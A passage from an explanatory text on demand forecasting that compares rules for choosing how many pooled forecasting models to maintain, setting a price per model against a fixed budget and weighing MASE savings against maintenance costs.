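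*A price per model* takes that cost into account. Suppose each model costs $500 a year to maintain and each reduction of 0.001 in MASE saves the company $2,000. Going from three pools to nine saves $22,000 and costs $3,000. Going from nine to 21 saves $4,000 and costs $6,000, so the company should stop at nine. It should use 21 pools if a model costs less than about $330, and three or fewer if it costs more than about $3,700. The λ in Nahrendorf and colleagues' programme plays a similar role but isn't expressed in dollars.

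*A fixed budget* suits a company with a firm limit, such as having staff who can check only eight models. With that limit, the company would choose the seven department pools. No price per model would lead to that choice, because at any price either three or nine pools gives a better balance of savings and cost.

If training time is the main constraint, the horizontal axis should show machine-hours instead of model count. The forecaster should also check that the differences in error exceed their variation between validation periods, and prefer fewer models if they don't. The error measure can matter more than the rule. On RMSSE, none of these partitions was noticeably better than the global network, so a company that judges forecasts by RMSSE would have little reason to maintain more than one of these networks.
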